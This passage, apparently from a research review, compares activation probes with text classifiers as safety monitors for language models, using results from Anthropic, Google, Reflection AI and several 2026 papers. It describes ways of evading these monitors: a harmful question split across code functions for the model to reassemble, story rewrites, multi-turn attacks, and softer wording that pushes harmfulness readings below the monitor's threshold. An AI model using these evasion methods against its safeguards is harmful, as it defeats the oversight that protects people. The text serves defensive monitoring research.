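These results bear on the third of the four questions, whether a reading clears a threshold set on another form. For requests surrounded by code, readings went from almost never clearing the threshold to almost always clearing it when the researchers changed only how they combined the token scores. Every long prompt contained code, so the test can't separate the effect of code from that of length. The harmful text was also a request in English, not a string inside one of the files.

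The selected probe also missed 26.25% of the attacks that developed over several turns and 42.46% of the attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 20.65% of the stories. But the probe flagged only 6.71% of harmless security questions, such as a request to explain a famous breach, while Flash flagged 14.09%.

The researchers calculated an overall error rate that counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. Flash's error rate was 2.04%, and the selected probe's was 2.64% at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Another version of the windowed probe had an error rate of 2.50%, also higher than Flash's, although the researchers write that it outperformed every language model.

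The two kinds of monitor can work together in a cascade. The probe passes prompts that score below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper one, and sends the rest to the language model. When the probe deferred to Flash on about 8% of prompts, the error was lower than for either monitor alone, although the error bars are wide and mostly overlap. Google has since put probes informed by this work into versions of Gemini that the public uses.

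### Anthropic's first-stage probe

Anthropic uses a probe to screen traffic for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had earlier found, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model. The probes add almost no computation because they use hidden states the model has already computed.

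*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the later system. At each token of the prompt and reply, its probe joins the hidden states from every layer into one long vector and computes a weighted sum. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, this takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion operations for a separate text classifier with 4 billion parameters.

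Training such a probe is awkward because the labels apply to whole exchanges. Suppose two conversations begin with the same harmless chemistry question, and only one of them turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the shared opening, even though nothing harmful has happened yet. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by averaging the scores over 16 tokens and then weighting each token's training loss by

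$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}},$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score and $\tau$, which they set to 1, controls how sharply the weights favour high scores. Tokens that already look harmful to the probe dominate the loss, and the rest of the conversation counts for little. If the scores in the invented file were already averages, its 40 harmful tokens would make up 1% of the file but receive about 48% of the weight. In a harmless conversation, the same rule concentrates the penalty on the worst false alarm.

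Both changes reduced the number of successful attacks in a fixed set of about 7,000 exchanges, and they worked best together. Using every layer also helped. In deployment, a moving average, which needs less storage, replaces the 16-token window.

If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, a text classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange. The final score is

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

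From December 2025 to January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues ran the system in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05% of queries. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, describes the 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries. Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries flagged. The two rates would be nearly the same if almost all traffic was harmless.

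The text classifier checks only what the probe flags, so false alarms are acceptable in the first stage but it must miss very little. A probe that reacts to dangerous subjects suits this role. At the same false-positive rate on general chat, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did.

One type of attack on Anthropic's earlier classifiers hid a harmful question in source code. Functions scattered through a program each returned a fragment of the question, such as `return " synthesize"`, and the prompt told the model to join the fragments and answer the result. No short window of such a file contains the question, so pooling methods that help detect a 40-token passage may find nothing. The researchers found that these attacks often became detectable once the model began to reply, because it reassembled the fragments. A monitor for code therefore needs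 to score tokens both while the model reads the file and while it replies.

OpenAI monitors its own agents in a similar way, with activation probes as the first layer and a language-model reviewer as the next (*How we detect frontier model misalignment*, 2026). Monitors that inspect hidden states may matter more as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that Anthropic's interpretability team was increasingly concerned that this would make problems harder to catch from a model's outputs and written reasoning. He said this made it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy such monitors.

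### Finding the harmful part of an agent session

An agent session mixes a user's requests with the model's reasoning, tool calls, tool results and code. One label for the whole session doesn't identify which parts were harmful, so in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) labelled the parts separately for their monitor, the Iris Cyber Probe. They built it at Reflection AI for the company's 501-billion-parameter model, Beam.

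A language model split each session into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation. A language-model judge then answered a fixed series of policy questions about each chunk and what came before it. If an answer was uncertain, the judge moved on to more specific questions or followed both possible answers, and it labelled the chunk only if every path led to the same verdict. A refusal that follows a harmful request can therefore count as harmless. When a harmful command and the reasoning that led to it form one chunk, an alarm during the reasoning counts as correct.

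The probe reduces the 5,120 numbers entering one of Beam's middle layers to 64 features and feeds these into a minGRU with a memory of 128 numbers. It has about 350,000 parameters and produces a new score after every token. Alfano and colleagues trained it on just over a million labelled chunks from 52,387 sessions. They used a version of Anthropic's weighted loss, applied within each chunk instead of across the whole exchange.

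Probes of the same type were trained either with chunk labels or with one label per session. They were scored with a form of AUROC that covers only false-positive rates below 10%, rescaled so that 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In one matched pair, the probe trained with chunk labels scored 0.900 on requests and 0.863 on the model's assistance, while the probe trained with session labels scored 0.641 and 0.614. Session labels did slightly better at identifying which sessions contained harm (0.958 against 0.947), so a probe can evidently recognise a harmful session even if it is poor at finding the harmful part.

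#### The comparison with a text monitor

The researchers compared the probe with Kimi K3, a large general-purpose model that received the text of each chunk, the earlier conversation and a written policy. Each monitor had separate thresholds for requests and assistance. The team set these so that at most 5% of the harmless validation sessions would raise any alarm. On 6,282 new sessions, the results were:

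| Measure | Iris Cyber Probe | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks caught | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmful requests caught | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| Harmful assistance caught | 92.4% | 67.5% |
| Harmless chunks flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Harmful sessions caught | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless sessions flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% |

The probe is better than Kimi K3 at locating harm, particularly in what the model itself writes. The two monitors nearly tie on whole sessions at this setting. With thresholds set for a 1% false-alarm target, the probe caught 80.2% of harmful sessions and Kimi K3 caught 64.9%.

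The probe led by 20 points on chunks partly because it flagged more of them, including more harmless ones. It still had a higher restricted AUROC, which compares the monitors at equal false-positive rates (0.884 versus 0.781).

A bigger problem is that the comparison doesn't isolate the value of hidden states. The probe learned from a million labels produced by the same procedure that labelled the test set, while Kimi K3 had only a prompt and one attempt per chunk. A text classifier with the same training might have matched the probe. The probe may also have learned to miss what the judge missed, and the judge saw only text.

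The difference can be small. In one session, a user described the destruction of a billing database as routine "sanitization" and asked the agent to overwrite it with random bytes. The probe flagged both the request and the chunk containing the agent's reasoning and command, which used the ordinary disk utility `dd`. Kimi K3 gave the two chunks harm scores of 55 and 50 out of 100, below its thresholds of 63 and 73, so it flagged neither.

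#### False alarms and timing

The probe flagged 21.0% of the chunks judged harmless in harmful sessions but only 0.80% of the chunks in entirely harmless ones. When Alfano and colleagues inspected the flagged chunks, many seemed to contain harm that the judge had missed. Another possible cause is that the probe's memory of a harmful request raises its scores on the harmless work that follows.

The memory helped overall. A probe that judged each token by its own hidden state caught 83.3% of the harmful chunks and had a restricted AUROC of 0.835. An attention probe similar to Google's scored 0.786. For whole sessions, all three designs scored between 0.930 and 0.950.

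An alarm also has to come early enough to be useful. There were 2,828 harmful test sessions. The first alarm came before the first harmful chunk in 279 of them, during it in 1,586 and after it in 795. In the other 168, there was no alarm. So in about a third of the sessions, no alarm had come by the end of the first harmful chunk.

The probe raised fewer false alarms on long harmless sessions than one might expect from the independent-token formula. It flagged 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, some with more than a million tokens. Three text monitors, including Kimi K3, flagged at most 0.09%, but they scored each session as a whole and used different thresholds. The text monitors also did better than the probe at low false-positive rates on isolated requests about cyberattacks, so the probe doesn't outperform them on every kind of input.

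#### Other kinds of sessions

Probe performance depended heavily on the source of the sessions. A probe trained only on researcher-generated sessions had a restricted AUROC of 0.937 on new sessions of that kind, but 0.698 on sessions from real use and outside suppliers. Including sessions from real use and outside suppliers in training raised the 0.698 to 0.836. Replacing simulated tools with real ones lowered the score by only about 0.012.

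The false-alarm rate at a single threshold also varied widely between sources of sessions, even within one type of misuse. With thresholds meant to give a 5% rate, the final probe flagged 2.5% of the harmless generated sessions, 6.9% of those from real use and about 19% of those from the security company Gray Swan, although the last figure is imprecise.

The monitor is fast enough for live use. Alfano and colleagues served Beam on four graphics processors and held back each generated token until its score arrived. With 64 simultaneous users, the probe reduced output by 0.6% when it ran on a fifth processor and by 4.8% when it shared one of the four. Sharing also increased the median wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

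The sessions contain plenty of code and tool output, but the researchers broke down their results by role, source and length, not by type of content. They don't report how well the probe finds harm in a string, a data file or a tool result. The probe is meant to detect help with cyberattacks, which usually depends on what a request or command would do, and its policy doesn't cover content such as an insult in a JSON row.

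Labelling by chunk would still suit the running example, because a labeller could mark the insult in the moderation fixture separately from the surrounding test code. A probe trained on many such labels might learn to locate abusive strings in long files. The labeller would first need a rule for whether abusive text counts as harmful when a program only mentions it. If labellers judged each chunk in light of the preceding text, as under Reflection AI's policy, the insult in the fixture might count as harmless.

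## Whether activation monitors catch what text filters miss

Reflection AI's cyber-misuse probe located harmful parts of agent sessions better than a text monitor did, but the probe was trained on a million labels, while the text monitor was trained on none. Other comparisons between activation monitors and text monitors are more informative, but their results conflict.

One argument for activation monitors is that the model's hidden states may already contain conclusions that a text filter would have to work out again from the words. The other is that activation monitors can need far less computation. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, estimate that one of their probes needs about 4.5 million arithmetic operations to check a typical exchange. A text monitor with 4 billion parameters needs about 3.4 trillion, roughly 760,000 times as many.

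The argument about information has a weakness, which a simplified model makes clear. Suppose a request has a harmfulness reading $z$, the model refuses when $z$ is above $c$, and the monitor flags when $z$ is above $t$. The monitor then catches a harmful request that the model would have answered only if

$$t < z \le c.$$

If the model doesn't detect the harm, $z$ is below both thresholds, so the model answers and the monitor doesn't flag the request. A text filter is usually a different model, so it may detect harm that the first model misses.

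### Requests that the model would answer

Most tests of monitors count every harmful request equally, including those the model would have refused anyway. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, counted these separately. He took 647 harmful requests from three public collections and used a language model to write indirect, direct and blunt versions of each. The plain request in the running example is direct. An indirect version might ask how to let a colleague know that the team would be happier without her.

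Two annotators checked 100 of these sets. They judged that all three versions made the same request in 97% and 100% of the sets, respectively, and that the indirect version was the least explicit in 88% and 83%. They were much less consistent about which of the other two versions was more explicit.

Karne sent every version to Gemma-4-31B eight times and counted a request as answered if at least one reply gave the harmful help. The model answered 340 of the indirect requests, 71 of the direct ones and 12 of the blunt ones. It refused 344 requests when they were blunt but answered them in a softer version. Two automatic graders judged the replies against the original requests and agreed that the model had still given a harmful answer to 86% of these 344. Human annotators rated nearly all of a sample of replies harmful.

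He then tested seven monitors on the same requests. Four were text filters. The other three used Gemma's own hidden states: a linear probe on the last token of the request, an attention probe on the whole prompt, and a version of Latent Guard, which compares a request with clusters of harmful and harmless ones. Karne set each threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from real chats. The table shows the results for the indirect versions, except for the last column, which counts how many of the 344 requests got past the monitor in a version that Gemma answered:

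| Monitor | AUROC | Caught, if the model refused | Caught, if the model answered | Missed out of 344 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (text) | 0.70 | 26% | 4% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard (text) | 0.85 | 55% | 26% | 245 |
| WildGuard (text) | 0.96 | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (text) | 0.86 | 63% | 55% | 153 |
| Linear probe | 0.91 | 67% | 21% | 270 |
| Attention probe | 0.92 | 71% | 22% | 259 |
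| Latent Guard | 0.83 | 66% | 24% | 261 |

The internal monitors caught more of the requests the model refused than any text filter did. On the requests it answered, where a monitor matters most, they beat only Llama Guard 3. This pattern would make sense if the monitors relied on much the same information as the model's refusals. AUROC does not reflect this weakness, since the attention probe had a higher AUROC than gpt-oss-safeguard but caught less than half as many of the answered requests.

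The answered requests may also have been less serious than the refused ones. Karne checked this for the text filters by splitting the requests into eight categories of harm. In every category, the filters together caught refused requests more often than answered ones, by a factor of 1.13 to 1.88. The factor was 1.78 for hate and harassment, the category closest to the running example. Severity can still vary within such broad categories, so the check doesn't rule out a difference in severity.

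Loosening the thresholds reduced the number of missed requests but produced many false positives. At a false-positive rate of 10%, the linear probe still missed 107 of the 344 requests and the attention probe missed 93. WildGuard missed 39.

### Softer wording lowers the reading

To find out why the internal monitors failed, Karne measured Gemma's harmfulness reading at the last instruction token, in standard deviations of the readings for harmless prompts. Refused requests averaged 3.1 in the indirect version and 4.9 in the blunt one. Answered requests averaged 1.2 to 1.5, however blunt they were, which is below Latent Guard's threshold of 2.1. The readings for the 344 requests averaged 3.8 lower in the version the model answered than in the blunt version. Softer wording had moved many of these requests below both the monitor's threshold and the point at which the model would refuse.

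The answered requests still had higher readings than typical harmless prompts, but the signal was too weak to be of much use in a monitor with a 1% false-positive rate.

The text filters had a related problem. Karne computed the average change in Qwen3Guard's hidden states from the indirect to the blunt version of a request. He then added half of that change to the hidden states for other indirect requests, leaving their text alone. This raised the share that Qwen3Guard flagged from 26% to 91%, while a random change of the same size had almost no effect. A change computed from harmless requests raised the share to 70%, so Qwen3Guard evidently treats bluntness itself as a sign of harm. Karne tried this on only one filter and on none of the internal monitors.

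### Running two monitors together

A probe with low recall could still be useful if it caught requests that the text filter missed. Karne tested all 21 pairs of his seven monitors, flagging a request if either monitor did. With each monitor at its original threshold, the best pair missed 108 of the 344 requests, compared with 153 for gpt-oss-safeguard alone. But the pair's false-positive rate was 1.8%, and at that rate gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 116. When Karne held each combination to a 1% false-positive rate, the best pair missed 163 requests and all seven monitors together missed 184, both more than the 153 that gpt-oss-safeguard missed alone.

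Karne attributes this to a shared blind spot. His figures suggest that the false-positive limit matters at least as much, because every monitor in a combination needs a stricter threshold to stay within it. If two monitors miss $a$ and $b$ of the 344 requests at those stricter thresholds, and their misses are unrelated, both should miss about

$$344 \times \frac{a}{344} \times \frac{b}{344}.$$

This predicts 186 joint misses for WildGuard and the attention probe, which had 205, and 203 for gpt-oss-safeguard and the attention probe, which had 201. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) likewise reports that two probes on the same model often failed together, but hardly more often than its baseline predicted.

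Converting the two monitors' scores to ranks and averaging them worked better for some pairs. Qwen3Guard, a middling text filter, and the linear probe together missed 225 requests, compared with 245 and 270 separately. But adding the same probe to gpt-oss-safeguard, the best text filter, raised its misses from 153 to 181.

Cunningham and colleagues found a larger benefit at Anthropic. On their fixed set of attempts to get help with weapons, a weighted average of a probe's score and a text classifier's score let through substantially fewer attacks than either monitor alone. It also outperformed a combination of two text classifiers. The probe's scores correlated less with the main text classifier's than the two text classifiers' scores did with each other, which suggests the probe used different information. The researchers chose the weights that performed best on the test exchanges, but equal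 weights worked nearly as well.

Two differences probably explain much of the contrast with Karne's results. Anthropic trained both monitors for the type of harm they had to find. Both monitors also checked the reply as well as the prompt, which helps because a harmful aim is harder to hide in a useful answer than in a request.

### Retraining a text filter

Karne also tried to remove the blind spot by fine-tuning Qwen3Guard on 450 of the harmful requests and testing it on the other 197. The table shows how the result depended on the training data. The last column is for XSTest, the set of safe prompts that contain alarming words:

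| Training data | Answered indirect requests caught | Harmless indirect prompts flagged | XSTest prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 23.8% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Harmful requests in their original wording, with ordinary harmless prompts | 42.2% | 0.2% | 13.7% |
| Harmful requests in all three versions, with ordinary harmless prompts | 97.8% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in all three versions | 88.9% | 1.1% | 9.4% |
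| The same, plus harmless requests with alarming words and a penalty for changing scores on harmless text | 87.6% | 1.1% | 4.8% |

When only harmful requests used indirect wording in training, the filter learned to treat such wording as a sign of harm. Adding harmless requests in the same three versions largely fixed this. False positives on alarming words were harder to remove. Even the last version of the filter flagged 12 times as many XSTest prompts as the original. It also caught only 23.4% of harmful requests that used persuasion, compared with 36.1% for the version in the row above.

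The usual remedy for false alarms is to add harmless prompts that look harmful. When Karne added 1,350 of these to the training data in the table's second row, the filter's recall on answered indirect requests fell to 3.5%. Many of the new prompts were indirect, so the filter learned to associate indirect wording with harmless prompts.

The same could happen with code. If every abusive string in the training data came from a moderation test and was labeled "harmless", a monitor might learn to ignore anything inside a test file. The training data would need both harmful and harmless examples in each form.

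Retraining raised a text filter's recall from 24% to 88–89% without access to the protected model's hidden states. On this problem, training data mattered far more than the choice between text and hidden states. The same data might improve a probe just as much, but Karne didn't retrain any of the internal monitors.

### Monitoring replies as the model writes them

Guan and colleagues made a fairer comparison, because they trained four probes and one of their two text monitors on the same 20,000 examples. The other text monitor was a version of Qwen3Guard that checks text as it appears. They tested all six on replies that Qwen2.5-32B had written to jailbreak prompts. The results on complete replies and during generation were:

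| Monitor | AUROC, complete replies | Harmful replies caught during generation | Typical position of first alarm | Safe replies flagged during generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, mean | 0.982 | 90.8% | 29% of the way through | 8.1% |
| Probe, last token | 0.972 | 61.8% | 26% | 14.5% |
| Probe, highest 16-token average | 0.971 | 91.3% | 14% | 1.7% |
| Probe, attention | 0.965 | 82.4% | 15% | 4.7% |
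| Fine-tuned text monitor | 0.995 | 57.5% | 16% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.996 | 94.8% | 3% | 5.8% |

Both text monitors ranked complete replies better than any probe. During generation, Qwen3Guard caught the most harmful replies and raised the earliest alarms, but the 16-token probe caught nearly as many and flagged less than a third as many safe replies. The fine-tuned text monitor did badly during generation despite its near-perfect AUROC on complete replies. The alarm positions are relative to the length of each reply, so they don't show whether an alarm came before the harmful part.

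The probes' thresholds were also less reliable. The researchers aimed for a 5% false-positive rate on complete replies. The text monitors came close, at 5.6% and 6.2%, but the probes flagged 10.4% to 19.0% of safe replies. Some error was likely because the researchers had set the thresholds on only 51 safe replies, but this was true for all six monitors.

A company can't always read the hidden states of the model it uses. Guan and colleagues therefore ran replies from two smaller models through Qwen2.5-32B to get hidden states. The best probe had AUROCs of 0.962 and 0.887, compared with 0.968 and 0.955 for the fine-tuned text monitor. The probe also lost its compute advantage, because it needed a separate run of a 32-billion-parameter model.

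They used the same method to test whether a monitor could predict a harmful reply from a model's reasoning, before the reply began. Text monitors that saw only the prompt did no better than chance, while the best probe on the reasoning had an AUROC of 0.696. When the text monitors also received the written reasoning, they scored 0.672 and 0.649 and ranked different replies to the same prompt better than the probe did. The benefit therefore came from seeing the reasoning, whether as text or as hidden states. A probe would have an advantage where the reasoning isn't available as text.

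### Why another study favours internal monitors

Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety From Within*, reached the opposite conclusion with a monitor called SIREN. It uses a linear probe on each layer to select the numbers most useful for detecting harm, gives more weight to layers whose probes performed well, and passes the selected numbers to a small neural network. The researchers compared it with text filters built from the same base models. They scored both with F1, which combines recall $R$ with precision $P$, the share of flags that are correct:

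$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Each score is the average of the scores for the harmful and harmless classes. Over seven public test sets, SIREN averaged 86.7 out of 100 on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, while the corresponding Qwen3Guard averaged 83.4. SIREN had the higher average in all four such pairings, although this version of Qwen3Guard scored higher on two of the seven test sets.

However, SIREN had an advantage in training. Jiao and colleagues trained it on about 237,000 examples from the training portions of the same seven collections, but ran the text filters as released. The collections define harmful content differently, and SIREN could learn all seven definitions. This advantage can't fully explain the results, because SIREN also beat the filters on a collection of reasoning traces it had never seen, by an average of 11.2 points for the largest models.

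The researchers also attached SIREN to the text filters themselves, which are language models with their own hidden states. Using SIREN instead of the filters' written verdicts raised the average score from 83.4 to 87.6 for Qwen3Guard and from 77.0 to 87.1 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3, again with the help of SIREN's extra training. So a company that can't read its main model's hidden states could still use a probe on its filter.

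The studies differ enough that their verdicts aren't really contradictory:

| Study | What the monitors checked | Training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karne | Requests, with those the model answered scored separately | Probes on 3,000 prompts; text filters as released | Three of four text filters caught more answered indirect requests |
| Guan and colleagues | Replies to jailbreaks | Probes and one text monitor on the same 20,000 examples | Text monitors more accurate, probes far cheaper |
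| Jiao and colleagues | Prompts and replies from standard collections | SIREN on the same collections; text filters as released | SIREN better |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Attempts to get help with weapons | Both kinds for that subject | The combination best |

SIREN's result also does not show whether a monitor would catch the requests that matter most to Karne, because a monitor can score well on a standard collection by catching requests that the model would refuse.

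### When a probe would help with code

The closest comparison on source code concerns security flaws. In *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, Wiryadi (2026) trained a probe on each of five open models acting as code reviewers, using pairs of vulnerable and repaired Python functions, then tested the probes on 147 real vulnerabilities of other types. The probes scored the vulnerable function above its repaired version in 61–67% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. When asked for a written verdict, the same models gave the same answer for both functions in 72–97% of cases.

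The models' hidden states therefore contained information missing from their written verdicts, though the probabilities the models assigned to "yes" and "no" retained some of it. After step-by-step reasoning, these probabilities ranked the pair correctly in 45–58% of cases, and the probe's lead over them was statistically significant in only one of the five models. Wiryadi hasn't yet turned the rankings into a detector with a fixed threshold. The probes also tested for flaws in what code does, not harmful text in it.

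For harmful content in code, a probe could add to the model's own caution when $t < z \le c$. The best case is a model that registers the harm but refuses only at a very high reading. Tool use seems to create this situation, since Rodríguez and colleagues found that models with tools needed higher readings to refuse. If the same is true when GPT-5.4-mini silently writes a slur into a string literal, a probe could catch the slur. But if the string literal itself lowers the reading, as indirect wording did in Karne's experiment, a probe will miss much of the same content as the model. CodeAttack, which disguises a request as code, left the chat harmfulness reading near zero, so monitoring that reading at the prompt would add little.

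A probe also has to improve on the text filter, which is harder when the harm is explicit in the text. On Karne's blunt requests, three of the four text filters and both trained probes flagged 94–99%, so a second monitor would have caught few more. An insult in a string literal is also visible to a text filter. The main benefit of a probe would then be that it needs little compute, which could make it practical to scan every file.

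A probe is more likely to catch harm that a text filter misses when the words don't reveal the harm but the model has inferred it. For example, a mild message can become harassment if another part of the program sends it to the same person every minute. A model that understood the program might represent this in its hidden states, while a filter given only the message could not detect it. A filter given the whole program might do as well as the probe, but no one appears to have compared them.

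### False alarms in a million files

Even a low false-positive rate produces many false alarms when harmful files are rare. Suppose a company scans a million files, 1,000 of which are harmful, with a monitor that has Latent Guard's 24% recall and 1% false-positive rate. These rates come from chat requests, so the result is only an illustration. The monitor flags 240 of the harmful files and misses 760. It also flags 1% of the 999,000 harmless files, or 9,990. If $\pi$ is the share of files that are harmful, $R$ the recall and $F$ the false-positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is

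$$\frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F} = \frac{240}{240 + 9{,}990} \approx 2.3\%.$$

A reviewer would have to open about 43 flagged files to find one that was harmful. With gpt-oss-safeguard's 55% recall, 5.2% of the flags would be correct. Perfect recall would raise that only to 9.1%, so better recall alone can't prevent most flags from being false. A stricter threshold reduces the false alarms but misses more harmful files. When Karne set the threshold on Gemma's harmfulness reading to a 0.1% false-positive rate, only 8% of the answered indirect requests scored above it. In the example, those rates would produce 80 correct flags and 999 false ones.

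The false-positive rate also depends on the traffic. Karne's thresholds flagged 1% of harmless prompts from one collection of real chats but 2.0–3.6% of those from another. At the higher rates, the million files would produce about 20,000 to 36,000 false alarms. The rate could easily differ more between chats and source files than it did between these two collections of chats.

Legitimate moderation datasets and test fixtures would add more false alarms. If 20,000 of the harmless files were of this kind and the monitor flagged half of them, that would add 10,000 false alarms to the 9,790 from the other harmless files, and only 1.2% of all flags would be correct. Training data can make this worse. Gligorić and colleagues note that earlier work found quoted language mislabelled as harmful in collections of harmful text gathered by keyword. A monitor trained on those labels could learn to flag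 quotations.

One answer is to use the probe to select files for a slower text filter to check, much as Anthropic does with its own traffic. In the original example, the filter would read only 10,230 files instead of a million. It could reject many of the false alarms, but it would not receive the 760 harmful files that the probe missed. A looser threshold for the probe would pass more harmful files to the filter. At a 10% false-positive rate, half of the answered indirect requests cleared the threshold on Gemma's harmfulness reading. At those rates, the filter would receive 500 of the harmful files along with 99,900 harmless ones, and the other 500 would still go unchecked.
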